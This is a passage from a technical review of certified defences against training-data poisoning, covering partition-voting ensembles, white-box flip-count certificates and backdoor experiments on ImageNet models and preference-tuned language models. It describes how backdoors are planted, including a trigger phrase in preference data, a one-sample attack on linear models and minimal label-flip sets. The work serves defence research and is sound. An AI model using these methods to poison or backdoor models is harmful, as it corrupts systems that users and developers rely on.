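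The small size of the partitions explains the loss. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and dividing them among 16 base models leaves each with about 80. Voting corrects some of the resulting errors, but not enough to make up for the missing data.

The ensemble's low accuracy also caps certified accuracy at 18.29 per cent for every budget. A prediction can reach the maximum certificate of 8 changes only if all 16 base models agree, which is unlikely to happen often in an ensemble that misclassifies about four images in five.

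Each model in a smaller ensemble keeps more of the training data, but with k = 3 no certificate can cover more than one change. Wang and Feizi propose using the data-to-complexity ratio, the N/n of the Lethal Dose Conjecture, to guide the choice of ensemble size. They present evidence that it roughly predicts how many base models a defender can use before accuracy suffers. By that measure, 16 base models of this kind were too many for these low-resolution photographs.

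Whether the ensemble's robustness justifies its lower accuracy depends on how often the trigger appears and how much damage it does. Suppose a backdoored single model misclassifies every triggered image but keeps its accuracy of 52.53 per cent on ordinary ones. If a share q of all inputs carries the trigger, the model classifies 52.53 × (1 − q) per cent of inputs correctly. Its accuracy falls to the ensemble's 18.29 per cent only when q reaches about 65 per cent.

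The backdoored single model would therefore make fewer total errors than the ensemble of 16 unless about two-thirds of its inputs carried the trigger. But an error that an attacker can produce on demand, such as getting a forbidden image past a filter, may matter much more than an ordinary mistake. Even so, a classifier that is wrong more than 80 per cent of the time would be useless for most purposes, so the ensemble is more useful as evidence of how voting affects attacks than as a model to deploy.

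### Which inputs lose accuracy

Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular sub-populations of the data. Baracaldo and colleagues tested poisoning defences for such losses and found that many of them improved robustness but reduced fairness. They proposed a new metric for this harm and recommended including it in standard evaluations of defences. A second version under nearly the same title, *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2023), reports the same overall finding but describes the metric as an adaptation of an existing one.

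The metric is probably the one in *Poisoning* (2022), part of the documentation for Armory, a software package for testing models under attack. *Poisoning* attributes two new bias measures to the poisoning group of GARD, a US research programme on attacks against machine learning, but does not name the benchmark.

To compute them, Armory first splits each class into typical members and outliers. A separate pre-trained model converts every image into a set of internal activations, and a clustering score then separates the two groups. The groups are therefore statistical and need not match groups that a person would recognise, such as people of different ages.

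The measure called Model Bias is the difference between the model's accuracy on the two groups:

bias = (correct in group 1 / size of group 1) − (correct in group 2 / size of group 2)

The bias ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model is equally accurate on typical and unusual examples. Suppose a test set has 500 stop signs, 400 typical and 100 made unusual by snow or graffiti. An undefended model recognises 380 of the typical signs and 85 of the unusual ones, so its bias is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. A defended model recognises 360 and 60, so its bias is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The defended model's overall accuracy is 9 percentage points lower, but its accuracy on the unusual signs is 25 points lower.

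The other measure, Filter Bias, applies the same formula to the share of each group that a defence removes from the training set. It is relevant to defences that try to identify and delete poisoned samples. DPA deletes nothing, so only Model Bias applies to it.

Partitioning could plausibly cause such a bias. If the training set contains only 32 snow-covered stop signs, each of 16 base models trains on about two of them and may not learn to recognise them. The hash scatters the few samples of a rare but legitimate variant across the partitions, just as it scatters those of a rare trigger, so a defence that prevents base models from learning the trigger may also prevent them from learning the variant. This remains a hypothesis about DPA, because the benchmark's finding concerns many defences and its abstract does not list them.

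Armory's settings also show how attack budgets can mislead. For a dirty-label backdoor, the poisoned fraction refers to the class that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, while for Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack, it refers to the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class, a setting of 10 per cent therefore means 500 images for the backdoor and nominally 5,000 for Witches' Brew.

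### Poisoned preference data

The other experiments concern models that generate text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker studied poisoning of preference data, which developers use to make a language model more helpful and less harmful. Each item is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. Ghitu and Wicker used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and a training method called direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

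They tested three small open models: OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B (roughly 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters). For each model, they split the preference data into 20 partitions and trained a separate copy on each partition. Because all 20 copies started from the same pre-trained model, the certificates cover poison in the preference data but not in the much larger pre-training text.

The ensemble writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each of the 20 models votes for the next token, the ensemble adds the winner to the response, and all the models continue from the same text.

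### What the text certificates cover

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees against attacks within the budget. Stability means that no such attack can change any of the first L tokens. Validity means that none can make the ensemble produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

The distinction matters because many changes to a text are harmless. If poisoning changes the first word of a cleaning tip from "You" to "To", the response is no longer stable, but nobody is at risk. If it makes the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, the user could inhale toxic fumes.

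The validity certificate depends on the attacker's target. Suppose 10 of the 20 models start their response to a dangerous request with "Sorry", 8 with "I" and 2 with "Sure", and the attacker wants "Sure". Moving one vote from "Sorry" to "I" produces a tie at 9, so the stability certificate is 0. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker must move six votes, four from "Sorry" and two from "I", which gives 8 for "Sure" and 6 for each of the others. Moving five would produce a tie at best. The response is therefore valid under any four changes, and also under five unless "Sure" wins ties.

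An attacker can always change the fewest votes by taking them from whichever class currently leads. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, follows this strategy to calculate how many votes the attacker must change. The usual limit of 11 votes still applies, because any token with 11 of the 20 votes wins.

A phrase's certificate is the smallest of its tokens' certificates, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. The table gives the share of test prompts whose first token was certified using plain voting.

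| Model | Stable at 1 change | Stable at 9 changes | Valid at 1 change | Valid at 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.64% | 45.54% | 100% | 54.78% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.30% | 9.60% | 100% | 26.19% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.81% | 22.54% | 100% | 38.61% |

With 20 models, the paper's stability condition can certify at most nine changes, and only when all 20 models agree. Longer passages are harder to protect. The certified stable part of a response averaged about six tokens at one change and half a token or less at nine. For validity, the certified part averaged 20 to 25 tokens at one change and 8 to 9 tokens at nine.

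Run-off voting, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed for images, considerably raised the share of stable first tokens at nine changes, to between 42 and 62 per cent. A collective certificate, which calculates how many of 100 prompts a single poisoned dataset can affect, raised the share of valid first tokens at nine changes to more than 92 per cent for all three models.

### The attack on the language models

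The attack came from PoisonBench, a benchmark that Tingchen Fu and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker edits the preferred responses in about 10 per cent of the preference data to mention a chosen subject (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla). The trigger is the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. If the attack works, the model brings up the chosen subject when a prompt ends with that question and answers normally otherwise.

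Ten per cent of the dataset is thousands of preference pairs, but the certificate covers at most nine or ten changes. Each of the 20 partitions also contains many poisoned pairs. As in the larger ImageNet attacks, the certificate offers no protection.

Ghitu and Wicker measured attack success as how often the target subject appeared in responses to triggered prompts, minus how often it appeared in those of a model trained the same way on clean data. If a poisoned model mentioned Tesla in 36 per cent of triggered responses and the clean model did so in 1 per cent, attack success would be 35 per cent. The ImageNet success rates do not include this subtraction.

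They ran the attack at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token.

| Model | Subject | Single model, temperature 0.25 | 20 models, temperature 0.25 | Single model, temperature 0.8 | 20 models, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Immigration | 9.08% | 0.00% | 15.7% | 0.00% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% | 47.0% | 1.86% |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.56% | 37.1% | 2.97% |
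| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% | 48.9% | 5.73% |
| Gemma2-2B | Immigration | 1.33% | 0.29% | 3.34% | 0.44% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trump | 3.57% | 0.96% | 5.87% | 1.56% |
| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 4.53% | 0.37% | 8.40% | 0.89% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% | 13.3% | 1.11% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% | 40.5% | 2.90% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Trump | 26.8% | 1.41% | 32.3% | 1.48% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 8.87% | 0.29% | 11.9% | 0.22% |
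| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 24.1% | 1.63% | 31.1% | 1.93% |

The ensemble reduced attack success in all 24 comparisons, by a factor of at least 3.7 and usually ten or more. The average success rate across models and subjects fell from 18.1 to 1.2 per cent at the lower temperature and from 24.6 to 1.8 per cent at the higher one. The paper's headline reduction, from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent, is for the strongest attacks. The attack on Gemma2-2B was weak even without a defence.

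### The stealth score

A backdoor is easier to discover if the model often mentions Tesla in response to prompts without the trigger. The stealth score measures how well the attack avoids this. It equals 1 minus the absolute difference between how often the poisoned and clean models mention the subject on such prompts. A score of 100 per cent means that the two models mention it equally often.

For OLMo-1B and Tesla at temperature 0.8, the single model's stealth score was 73.9 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent for the ensemble. Without the trigger, the single model's rate of mentioning Tesla differed from the clean model's by 26.1 percentage points.

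A high stealth score is a success for the attacker only if the trigger also works. For OLMo-1B and immigration at temperature 0.25, the ensemble had a stealth score of 100 per cent and an attack success of zero, so the poison had no measurable effect on how often the ensemble mentioned immigration.

Together, the two measures suggest that the trigger had little effect in some ensembles. In the Tesla case at temperature 0.8, how often the ensemble mentioned Tesla differed from the clean level by 5.73 points with the trigger and by 6.4 points without it. Several Qwen1.5-4B ensembles show a similar pattern, with differences of about one or two points in both conditions. The score uses an absolute difference, so the direction of the change without the trigger is unknown. But a backdoor that has about the same effect with and without its trigger no longer gives the attacker much control.

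### Other reasons for the reduction

Partitioning the poison may not account for all of this reduction. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training constant, so the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voting models for 250. In both cases the learning rate rose gradually over the first 100 steps. This warm-up was 2 per cent of the single model's training but 40 per cent of each voting model's.

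The voting models may therefore have learned less from the preference data overall, including less of the backdoor. Training a single model for 250 steps on the poisoned data would have helped separate the two effects, but the paper does not report this test. It also does not report how helpful or harmless the ensembles' responses were compared with the single model's, so there is no counterpart to the ImageNet accuracy figures.

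Voting on tokens can also suppress a behaviour that every base model has partly learned. Suppose each of 20 poisoned models independently has a 30 per cent chance of choosing "Tesla" at some point in a response, and otherwise chooses the same harmless word. "Tesla" then wins more than half the votes about 1.7 per cent of the time. If each model's chance were 70 per cent, "Tesla" would win about 95 per cent of the time.

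In this simplified case, voting almost eliminates a minority tendency and strengthens a majority one, even though it doesn't protect any base model from poison. Real models trained from the same starting point will not choose independently, so the effect will be smaller. It could still account for part of the reduction, since the attack succeeded less than half the time against every individual model in the table.

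Partitioning may hurt performance less in language models that have already learned most of what they need. In a separate experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 partitions of 100. The ensemble called the right tool in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning.

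The median validity certificate was 249 changes, just below the ceiling of 250 and by far the largest certificate in the paper. However, 249 changes amount to only 0.5 per cent of the 50,000 training examples, and the certificate does not guarantee that the ensemble's original choice of tool was right. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. The paper does not report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all the examples, which would show how much accuracy was lost by partitioning the data. Its attack experiments do not include this ensemble.

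### Weak and strong triggers

In both the ImageNet and language experiments, aggregation defences held against attacks far beyond their certified budgets. The one-pixel backdoor and the preference attack put poison in essentially every partition, yet both had little success against the ensembles. Wang and Feizi attribute this to poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less effective when the training set shrinks, even if the share of poisoned samples stays the same.

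The image experiments tested the defence harder than the language experiments did. Wang and Feizi included a trigger, a large black square, that succeeded on more than 98 per cent of images against a single model. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded almost as often against the ensemble. In the language experiments, the strongest preference attack reached only 48.9 per cent against a single model, so these results don't show whether 20 voting models would withstand a backdoor that a single model learns as reliably as the black square. None of the attacks in either study was tailored to the partitions.

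## How many poisoned samples it takes to change one vote

In the strongest ImageNet result, each of the 16 partitions received about 80 one-pixel poisoned images on average, and the attack still failed. A black-box certificate treats a vote as lost once its partition receives one poisoned sample. To improve on this certificate, the defender must find out how many poisoned samples each base model withstands on a given input.

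*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls the black-box premise the unit-cost assumption and argues that it is often too pessimistic, because one training sample can change a real model only by a limited amount. How pessimistic it is depends on what the attacker can change and how much data each base model is trained on.

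### When one sample is enough

The assumption that one poisoned sample can change a vote can hold if the attacker can insert any sample they choose. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one inserted sample can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The attacker picks a random direction in the input space. When inputs have many dimensions, this direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean training samples, so the clean data have little effect on how the classifier responds to changes along it. The attacker then inserts one sample far out along that direction and labels it with the target class. To fit this sample, the classifier has to give the direction some weight. At test time, the attacker adds a large multiple of the same sample to an input, which outweighs everything else in the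 classifier's score.

The attacker does not need to see the clean data, but does need to know some facts about them and about the training procedure. For a linear classifier, the inserted sample's length r has to satisfy

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where n is the number of training samples, R is the largest length of a clean input, τ is a small number that limits how closely the random direction aligns with any clean sample, and C is the training procedure's regularisation setting. When nτR is large, the required length is roughly nτR, which is proportional to n. A base model with a fiftieth of the data would then need a poisoned sample only about a fiftieth as long. Partitioning therefore makes this attack easier against each individual base model, although the attacker has to repeat it in several partitions.

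Peinemann and colleagues extended the proof to multi-layer networks under further conditions. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, they reached a 100 per cent attack success rate with much shorter samples than the proof requires. They did not study whether a filter for unusual samples would catch the poison.

An attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for small sets of training labels that, when flipped, change a single prediction of a logistic regression model. They added labels to the set in order of estimated influence until the estimated output crossed the decision threshold, then retrained the model to check. When the method found a set, it often contained less than 2 per cent of the training labels. In two examples from a hate-speech dataset with 9,632 training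 texts, it contained a single label. Retraining confirmed the change for 39 to 87 per cent of the test examples, depending on the dataset and features. The size of each confirmed set is an upper bound on the number of flips needed.

Two per cent of 9,632 labels is about 193, but 2 per cent of a 50-image partition is one. Nobody has shown that the same percentage applies to image classifiers. If it does, the one-flip assumption could be far too cautious for large partitions and roughly right for small ones.

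### From flip counts to a certificate

EnsembleCert, the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, replaces the assumption with actual counts for label-flipping attacks. For each test input, the defender first calculates f(i, c), the smallest number of labels in partition i that an attacker must flip to make base model i vote for class c. The count is zero for the class the model already votes for. The defender then finds the set of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest total flips. The counts can be added because each label belongs to only one partition.

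In the earlier example, 11 base models vote for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for bird, and cat would win a tie against dog. Suppose the four dog votes easiest to move to cat take 5, 8, 9 and 12 flips. Moving all four takes 34 flips and puts cat ahead by 8 to 7. If no other way to change the output needs fewer flips, 33 flips cannot change it, so the certificate rises from 3 to 33. The black-box certificate is the special case in which every vote takes one flip to move, so the same four moves would take 4 flips and the certificate would be 3 again.

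Most of the work in computing the certificate is checking the attacker's other options. After three votes have moved from dog to cat, dog leads by only 8 to 7, so moving the bird model's vote to cat would create a tie, which cat wins. If changing that vote took 7 flips, the total would be 5 + 8 + 9 + 7 = 29, and the certificate would be 28. The attacker could also make bird win by moving five votes from dog to bird.

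### The integer program

To cover every route, Mohgaonkar and colleagues write the attacker's task as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let x(i, c) be 1 if model i votes for class c after the attack and 0 if it does not. For a target class a, the attacker's problem is to minimise

Σᵢ Σ_c f(i, c) · x(i, c)

subject to two conditions:

- Σ_c x(i, c) = 1 for every model i, so that each model casts exactly one vote.
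- Σᵢ x(i, a) − Σᵢ x(i, c) ≥ t(c) for every class c other than a, so that a wins. Here t(c) is 1 if c would win a tie against a, and 0 if a would win it.

The defender solves this for every class except the original winner, takes the lowest cost and subtracts one.

Trying every combination of votes is feasible only for the smallest ensembles. With three classes, 16 models can vote in about 43 million combinations. With ten classes, 1,000 models can vote in 10^1000. Two simplifications make the problem manageable.

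The first is to require only that the target class overtakes the original winner, whatever happens to the other classes. This can underestimate how many poisoned samples a particular target needs. For example, cat might overtake dog, the original winner, while bird is ahead of both. But the same number of samples would then have changed the ensemble's output to bird, and the calculation for bird takes this into account. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the minimum over all targets stays the same.

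When only two classes matter, an attacker has at most three useful options for each base model. The table shows them for an attacker who wants cat to overtake dog.

| Original vote | Vote after the attack | Reduction in dog's lead over cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat | 2 |
| Dog | Whichever class costs the fewest flips | 1, or 2 if that class is cat |
| Bird | Cat | 1 |
| Any | Unchanged | 0 |

The attacker has to choose one option for each model so that the reductions add up to at least 7 with the fewest total flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which involves choosing exactly one item from each of several groups while balancing total value against total weight. A standard algorithm goes through the models one at a time and records the fewest flips needed for each possible total reduction. For each target class, its running time grows with the square of the number of models.

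Choosing the options that take the fewest flips per unit of reduction would not always work. After the first three dog votes, only one more unit is needed. The fourth dog vote takes 12 flips for a reduction of 2, or 6 per unit, while the bird vote takes 7 flips for a reduction of 1. The bird vote is the better choice, even though it takes more flips per unit.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe EnsembleCert as the first white-box framework for these ensembles, but Hammoudeh and Lowd had already proved a result for regression and two-class classification that adds up the number of poisoned samples needed to change each vote. With only two possible votes, every changed vote narrows the lead by the same amount, so the attacker picks the votes that take the fewest samples to change and doesn't have to solve a knapsack problem.

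Hammoudeh and Lowd had no efficient way to find large counts. For each base model, they left out each of its n training samples in turn and retrained. If all n + 1 versions cast the same vote, an attacker who can only delete samples needs at least two deletions to change it. Ruling out pairs of deletions as well would have required training on the order of n² versions. Even a count of two was useful, though. On a dataset of spam emails, weighting the votes in this way and training on overlapping subsets gave better certified accuracy than unweighted ensembles when each model was trained on only a small share of the data.

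### Counting flips in very wide networks

For most neural networks, finding the exact number of label flips needed to change a vote would require retraining with every possible set of flipped labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second method, ScaLabelCert, avoids this by analysing infinitely wide networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description.

The description uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the network's output on another. The kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the network's parameters at the two inputs, averaged over random initialisations. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the trained network gives the same outputs as a classical kernel method. That method is a support vector machine (SVM) if the network is trained with a soft-margin loss,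 and kernel regression if it is trained with a regularised squared error.

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, an SVM classifies a test input t by the sign of

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ Q(t, i)

where yᵢ is the label of training sample i, Q(t, i) is the kernel between that sample and the test input, and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a chosen limit C. Training sets the weights, so flipping one label can change all of them. LabelCert, the method of Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, dealt with this exactly by mixed-integer programming, but it was practical only for a few hundred training samples.

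ScaLabelCert makes C small enough to remove the difficulty. If

C · Σⱼ |Q(i, j)| ≤ 1

for every training sample i, then training sets all the weights to C, whatever the labels are. Under this condition, raising any weight never makes the training objective worse, so each weight ends at its limit. The prediction is then the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, i). In effect, all the training samples vote on the test input, and the kernel fixes how much each vote counts.

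Flipping a training label reverses the sign of that sample's contribution to the predicted class. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the largest contributions first, since no other set of the same size reduces the total by more. Suppose that six samples contribute 4, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −2, for a total of 10. Flipping one of the 4s reduces the total to 2, and flipping the other reduces it to −6, which changes the prediction. The attacker therefore needs exactly two flips. Finding them only requires sorting the contributions, which is fast even for 50,000 samples.

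Kernel regression does not need a small C. Its weights are (Q_train + λI)⁻¹ Q_t, where Q_train is the kernel matrix of the training samples, Q_t contains the kernel values between those samples and the test input, I is the identity matrix and λ is the regularisation strength. The labels do not appear in this expression, so flipping them leaves the weights unchanged.

With more than two classes, each training sample adds its weight to the score of its labelled class. For a single model, ScaLabelCert still finds the exact number of flips needed to change the prediction to any other class. EnsembleCert also needs the number for each particular class, which is NP-hard to find. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound gives a valid certificate, and the upper bound comes from a set of flips that does change the prediction to that class. In their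 plots, the resulting bounds for the ensemble almost coincide, so the certificate for these ensembles is very close to the best possible attack.

### What is lost at ordinary width

Real networks have a finite width, so their outputs differ from those of the kernel method. For the SVM, the difference is at most on the order of (ln w)/√w with high probability, where w is the number of neurons in the narrowest layer. This expression is about 0.22 for 1,000 neurons and 0.014 for a million, but the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. If the kernel method's margin on a test input is smaller than the difference, the real network may give a different answer. The flip counts are exact for the kernel method, but for a network they become exact only as its width approaches infinity.

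The widths needed to guarantee a close match can be large. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) estimates them for one step of the theory, which concerns how close a randomly initialised network's kernel is to its average. Even in a tiny test setting, the estimate was 14,000 to 18,000 neurons, compared with about 1.7 million using a standard bound. Narrower networks may also follow the kernel closely, but the bound does not guarantee it.

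Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested EnsembleCert on finite networks, using a method by Philip Sosnin and colleagues that tracks the range of values each parameter could take during training on poisoned labels. The certificates are valid for networks of any width, but the ranges quickly become too large to be useful, so the test used only linear base models and a few partitions of CIFAR-10. The white-box certificates were still substantially larger than the black-box ones.

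The main CIFAR-10 experiments used features from a pre-trained SimCLR model as inputs to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its inputs, so the results are about linear classifiers on fixed features, much like those that Levine and Feizi used for SS-DPA. For MNIST, the base models had one convolutional layer and also used pre-trained features.

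### Fewer partitions, larger certificates

The table gives the median certificates for kernel regression, counted in label flips, with the black-box ceiling of k/2 for comparison.

| Dataset | λ | Partitions | Images per partition | Black-box ceiling | EnsembleCert median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 5,000 | 6 | 356 |
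| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 82 |

With 10 partitions on CIFAR-10, the white-box median is more than 40 times the highest possible black-box certificate. An attacker never has to change more than six of the ten votes, so at the median, changing those six takes at least 220 flips, an average of about 37 per vote rather than the assumed one.

As the partitions shrink, the flip counts fall and the white-box certificate converges to the black-box one. A partition of 50 CIFAR-10 images has only about five labels per class, so a single flip can plausibly decide a vote. Once the two certificates meet, further analysis of the base models cannot raise the certificate, because label-flipping attacks slightly larger than the certified size can succeed.

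The regularisation strength largely determines whether more partitions help. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the base models depended heavily on individual labels. A few flips could change a vote even in a large partition, so EnsembleCert gained little over the black-box certificate, and the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. Strong regularisation makes each prediction depend on many labels, and dividing the data then removes some of that protection.

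The SVM results varied less. On CIFAR-10 and on a version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s, the median stayed roughly constant as the number of partitions rose, until it met the black-box certificate. On the full MNIST, the median fell sharply, then levelled off.

These comparisons hold the type of base model and its regularisation fixed. A setting of λ = 100 that suits 5,000 images may be too strong for 50, which could account for part of the drop from 219 to 173. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 linear classifiers, using the same SimCLR features, had a black-box median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 219 here. On MNIST, their ensemble of 1,200 had a median of 485, compared with 356 here. EnsembleCert shows that a small ensemble can be far more robust than its black-box certificate suggests, but these kernel regression results do not establish that a small ensemble is more robust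 than the best large one.

The medians are also defined differently. Levine and Feizi count all test images, including misclassified ones, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified images. The second definition gives higher values and can hide a loss of accuracy, which matters because strong regularisation and a small C both trade some accuracy for robustness. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains competitive when C is small enough for ScaLabelCert, but acknowledge that such a value may not be best for clean data.

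EnsembleCert also takes longer to compute than a vote count. On CIFAR-10, certifying one test image took about 5 seconds with 50 partitions and just under 2 minutes with 500.

### Single models and their ensembles

Because ScaLabelCert does not need votes, it can also certify a single model trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM had non-trivial certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips, or 2 per cent of the training set. Levine and Feizi's ensembles could not certify any image beyond 500 flips.

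In several of the comparisons, the single model had much higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model. The clearest case is kernel regression on the two-class version of MNIST. The single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80 per cent at the number of flips where that of the best ensemble, with 10 partitions, reached zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not run this test on the full datasets because kernel regression needs the kernel between every pair of training samples, which means 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10. They found the same advantage for smoothed linear classifiers, which are robust because labels are randomly changed during training.

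A calculation by Hammoudeh and Lowd shows how this can happen. They suppose that a single nearest-neighbour classifier trained on all the data withstands R changes. Splitting the data at random into T partitions leaves each base model with about 1/T of the relevant neighbours, so it withstands about R/T changes. The attacker has to defeat only about half of the base models, even if they all agree at the start. The ensemble therefore withstands about

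(T/2) × (R/T) = R/2

changes. If the single model withstands 200, an ensemble of 10 withstands about 100, because the attacker has to defeat five models at a cost of about 20 each. An ensemble of 100 also withstands about 100, with 50 models at a cost of about 2 each. Against the single model, the attacker has to outweigh the evidence in the whole training set, while against an ensemble half of it is enough.

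The same calculation may explain the SVM results. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that an SVM with a small C is a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier. The estimate of R/2 does not depend on T, which fits the nearly constant medians. The estimate stops applying when the partitions are so small that R/T falls below one, because changing a vote takes at least one flip.

Voting helps more when the base models are fragile. If one flip can change a model's vote regardless of how much data the model is trained on, an ensemble of 1,000 can certify up to 500 flips, while a single model can't certify any. The results for weakly regularised kernel regression are closer to this case.

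### Attackers who can change images

None of these white-box certificates covers an attacker who changes images. ScaLabelCert relies on the kernel staying fixed while the labels change, but a poisoned image would alter the kernel. Poisoned images could also corrupt the shared feature extractor, as in SS-DPA. The certificate of 219 label flips therefore does not cover backdoors like those on ImageNet.

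EnsembleCert's second step would work for other attacks if someone supplied the counts. For a clean-label attack, f(i, c) could be the number of images an attacker has to perturb slightly to change model i's vote to class c. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that computing such counts efficiently at scale is still an open problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise knew of no efficient general method for insertions and deletions, except for nearest-neighbour models and ensembles.

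Better counts might not produce larger certificates. If an attack like that of Peinemann and colleagues works against each base model, the correct count for an input with the trigger is 1, so the white-box certificate would be no larger than the black-box one.

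## Why dividing the data can weaken an attack

A hash function spreads poisoned samples roughly evenly over the partitions, so each partition contains about the same share of poison as the full training set. In the largest one-pixel attack on ImageNet, 0.3 per cent of all training images carried the trigger, as did about the same share in each of the 16 partitions. Yet the attack succeeded on 80.89 per cent of images against a single model and 2.13 per cent against the ensemble.

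The certificate cannot explain this difference, because its proof relies on some partitions staying clean. Either the base models learned the backdoor less well than the single model did, or the placement of the poison or the voting weakened the attack.

### Poisoning overfitting

Wang and Feizi argue that the base models learned the backdoor less well because of poisoning overfitting, the drop in attack success when the training set shrinks but the poisoned share stays the same. A backdoor works only if the model generalises from the poisoned training images to new images with the same trigger. If the training set contains thousands of images that have little in common except one black pixel and the label "class 0", the model can learn to connect the two. If it contains only a few dozen, the model may fit them using their other features, so the pixel has little effect on new images.

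Wang and Feizi support this by considering the opposite case. If an attack's success depended only on the percentage of poison, every base model would be as vulnerable as a single model trained on all the data, so aggregation should add no robustness beyond the certificate. They therefore treat poisoning overfitting as an assumption about both the learning algorithm and the attack. It may hold for some combinations and fail for others, and they suggest that attackers could look for attacks that avoid it.

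The published evidence for this explanation is indirect. The definition concerns one model trained on datasets of different sizes, but the experiments give attack success rates only for whole ensembles. An ensemble's rate could also be low because the poison missed many partitions, or because voting suppressed a backdoor that every base model had partly learned.

### Partitions that receive no poison

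The expected number of partitions that receive poison is easy to calculate. A randomly placed sample misses a given partition with probability 1 − 1/k, so m samples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^m. On average, the number of partitions that receive at least one poisoned sample is therefore

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^m)

The table gives the result for 16 partitions.

| Poisoned samples | Average number of partitions reached |
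|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 14.0 |
| 64 | 15.7 |
| 128 | 16.0 |

The ImageNet results suggest that one stamped image is often not enough to change a base model's vote. If it were, the 32 images in the smallest attack would have given class 0 about 14 of the 16 votes on nearly every validation image. With the large square as the trigger, the ensemble chose class 0 on only 22.51 per cent of them. In the one-pixel attack with 1,281 poisoned images, every partition almost certainly received at least one, but the success rate was 0.35 per cent.

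With random placement, the attacker needs only a few more samples. It takes about 13 randomly placed samples on average to reach nine of 16 partitions, compared with nine if the attacker could choose the partitions. That is about 1.4 times as many, while the one-pixel attack exceeded the certificate's ceiling by a factor of about 160.

Uneven placement can still matter at small budgets if a base model needs several poisoned samples. With 32 poisoned samples, only about five of the 16 partitions receive three or more. If a base model needed three stamped images to learn the square, the attacker would control about five votes, even though 14 partitions contained poison.

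### What voting contributes

Voting suppresses errors that few base models make and amplifies those that most make, as in the earlier example of 20 language models. The table shows the size of this effect for 15 base models, assuming that the trigger fools each one independently with the same probability and that the attacker must fool a majority.

| Chance of fooling each base model | Chance of fooling the majority |
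|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 78.7% |
| 70% | 95.0% |

Voting can thus reduce the attack success rate from 30 to 5 per cent even if every base model is exactly as vulnerable as a single model trained on all the data. The claim that aggregation adds nothing without poisoning overfitting is therefore too strong for attacks that usually fail against each base model. The calculation exaggerates the effect of voting if the base models make the same errors. They all learn from the same trigger and target class, so an image that fools one is more likely to fool the others. If the same 30 per cent of images fooled every base model, the ensemble's rate would also be 30 per cent. If instead 20 per cent of images fooled every base model, and each remaining image fooled each model independently with probability 12.5 per cent, each base model's rate would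 still be 30 per cent, but the ensemble's would be about 20 per cent instead of 5.

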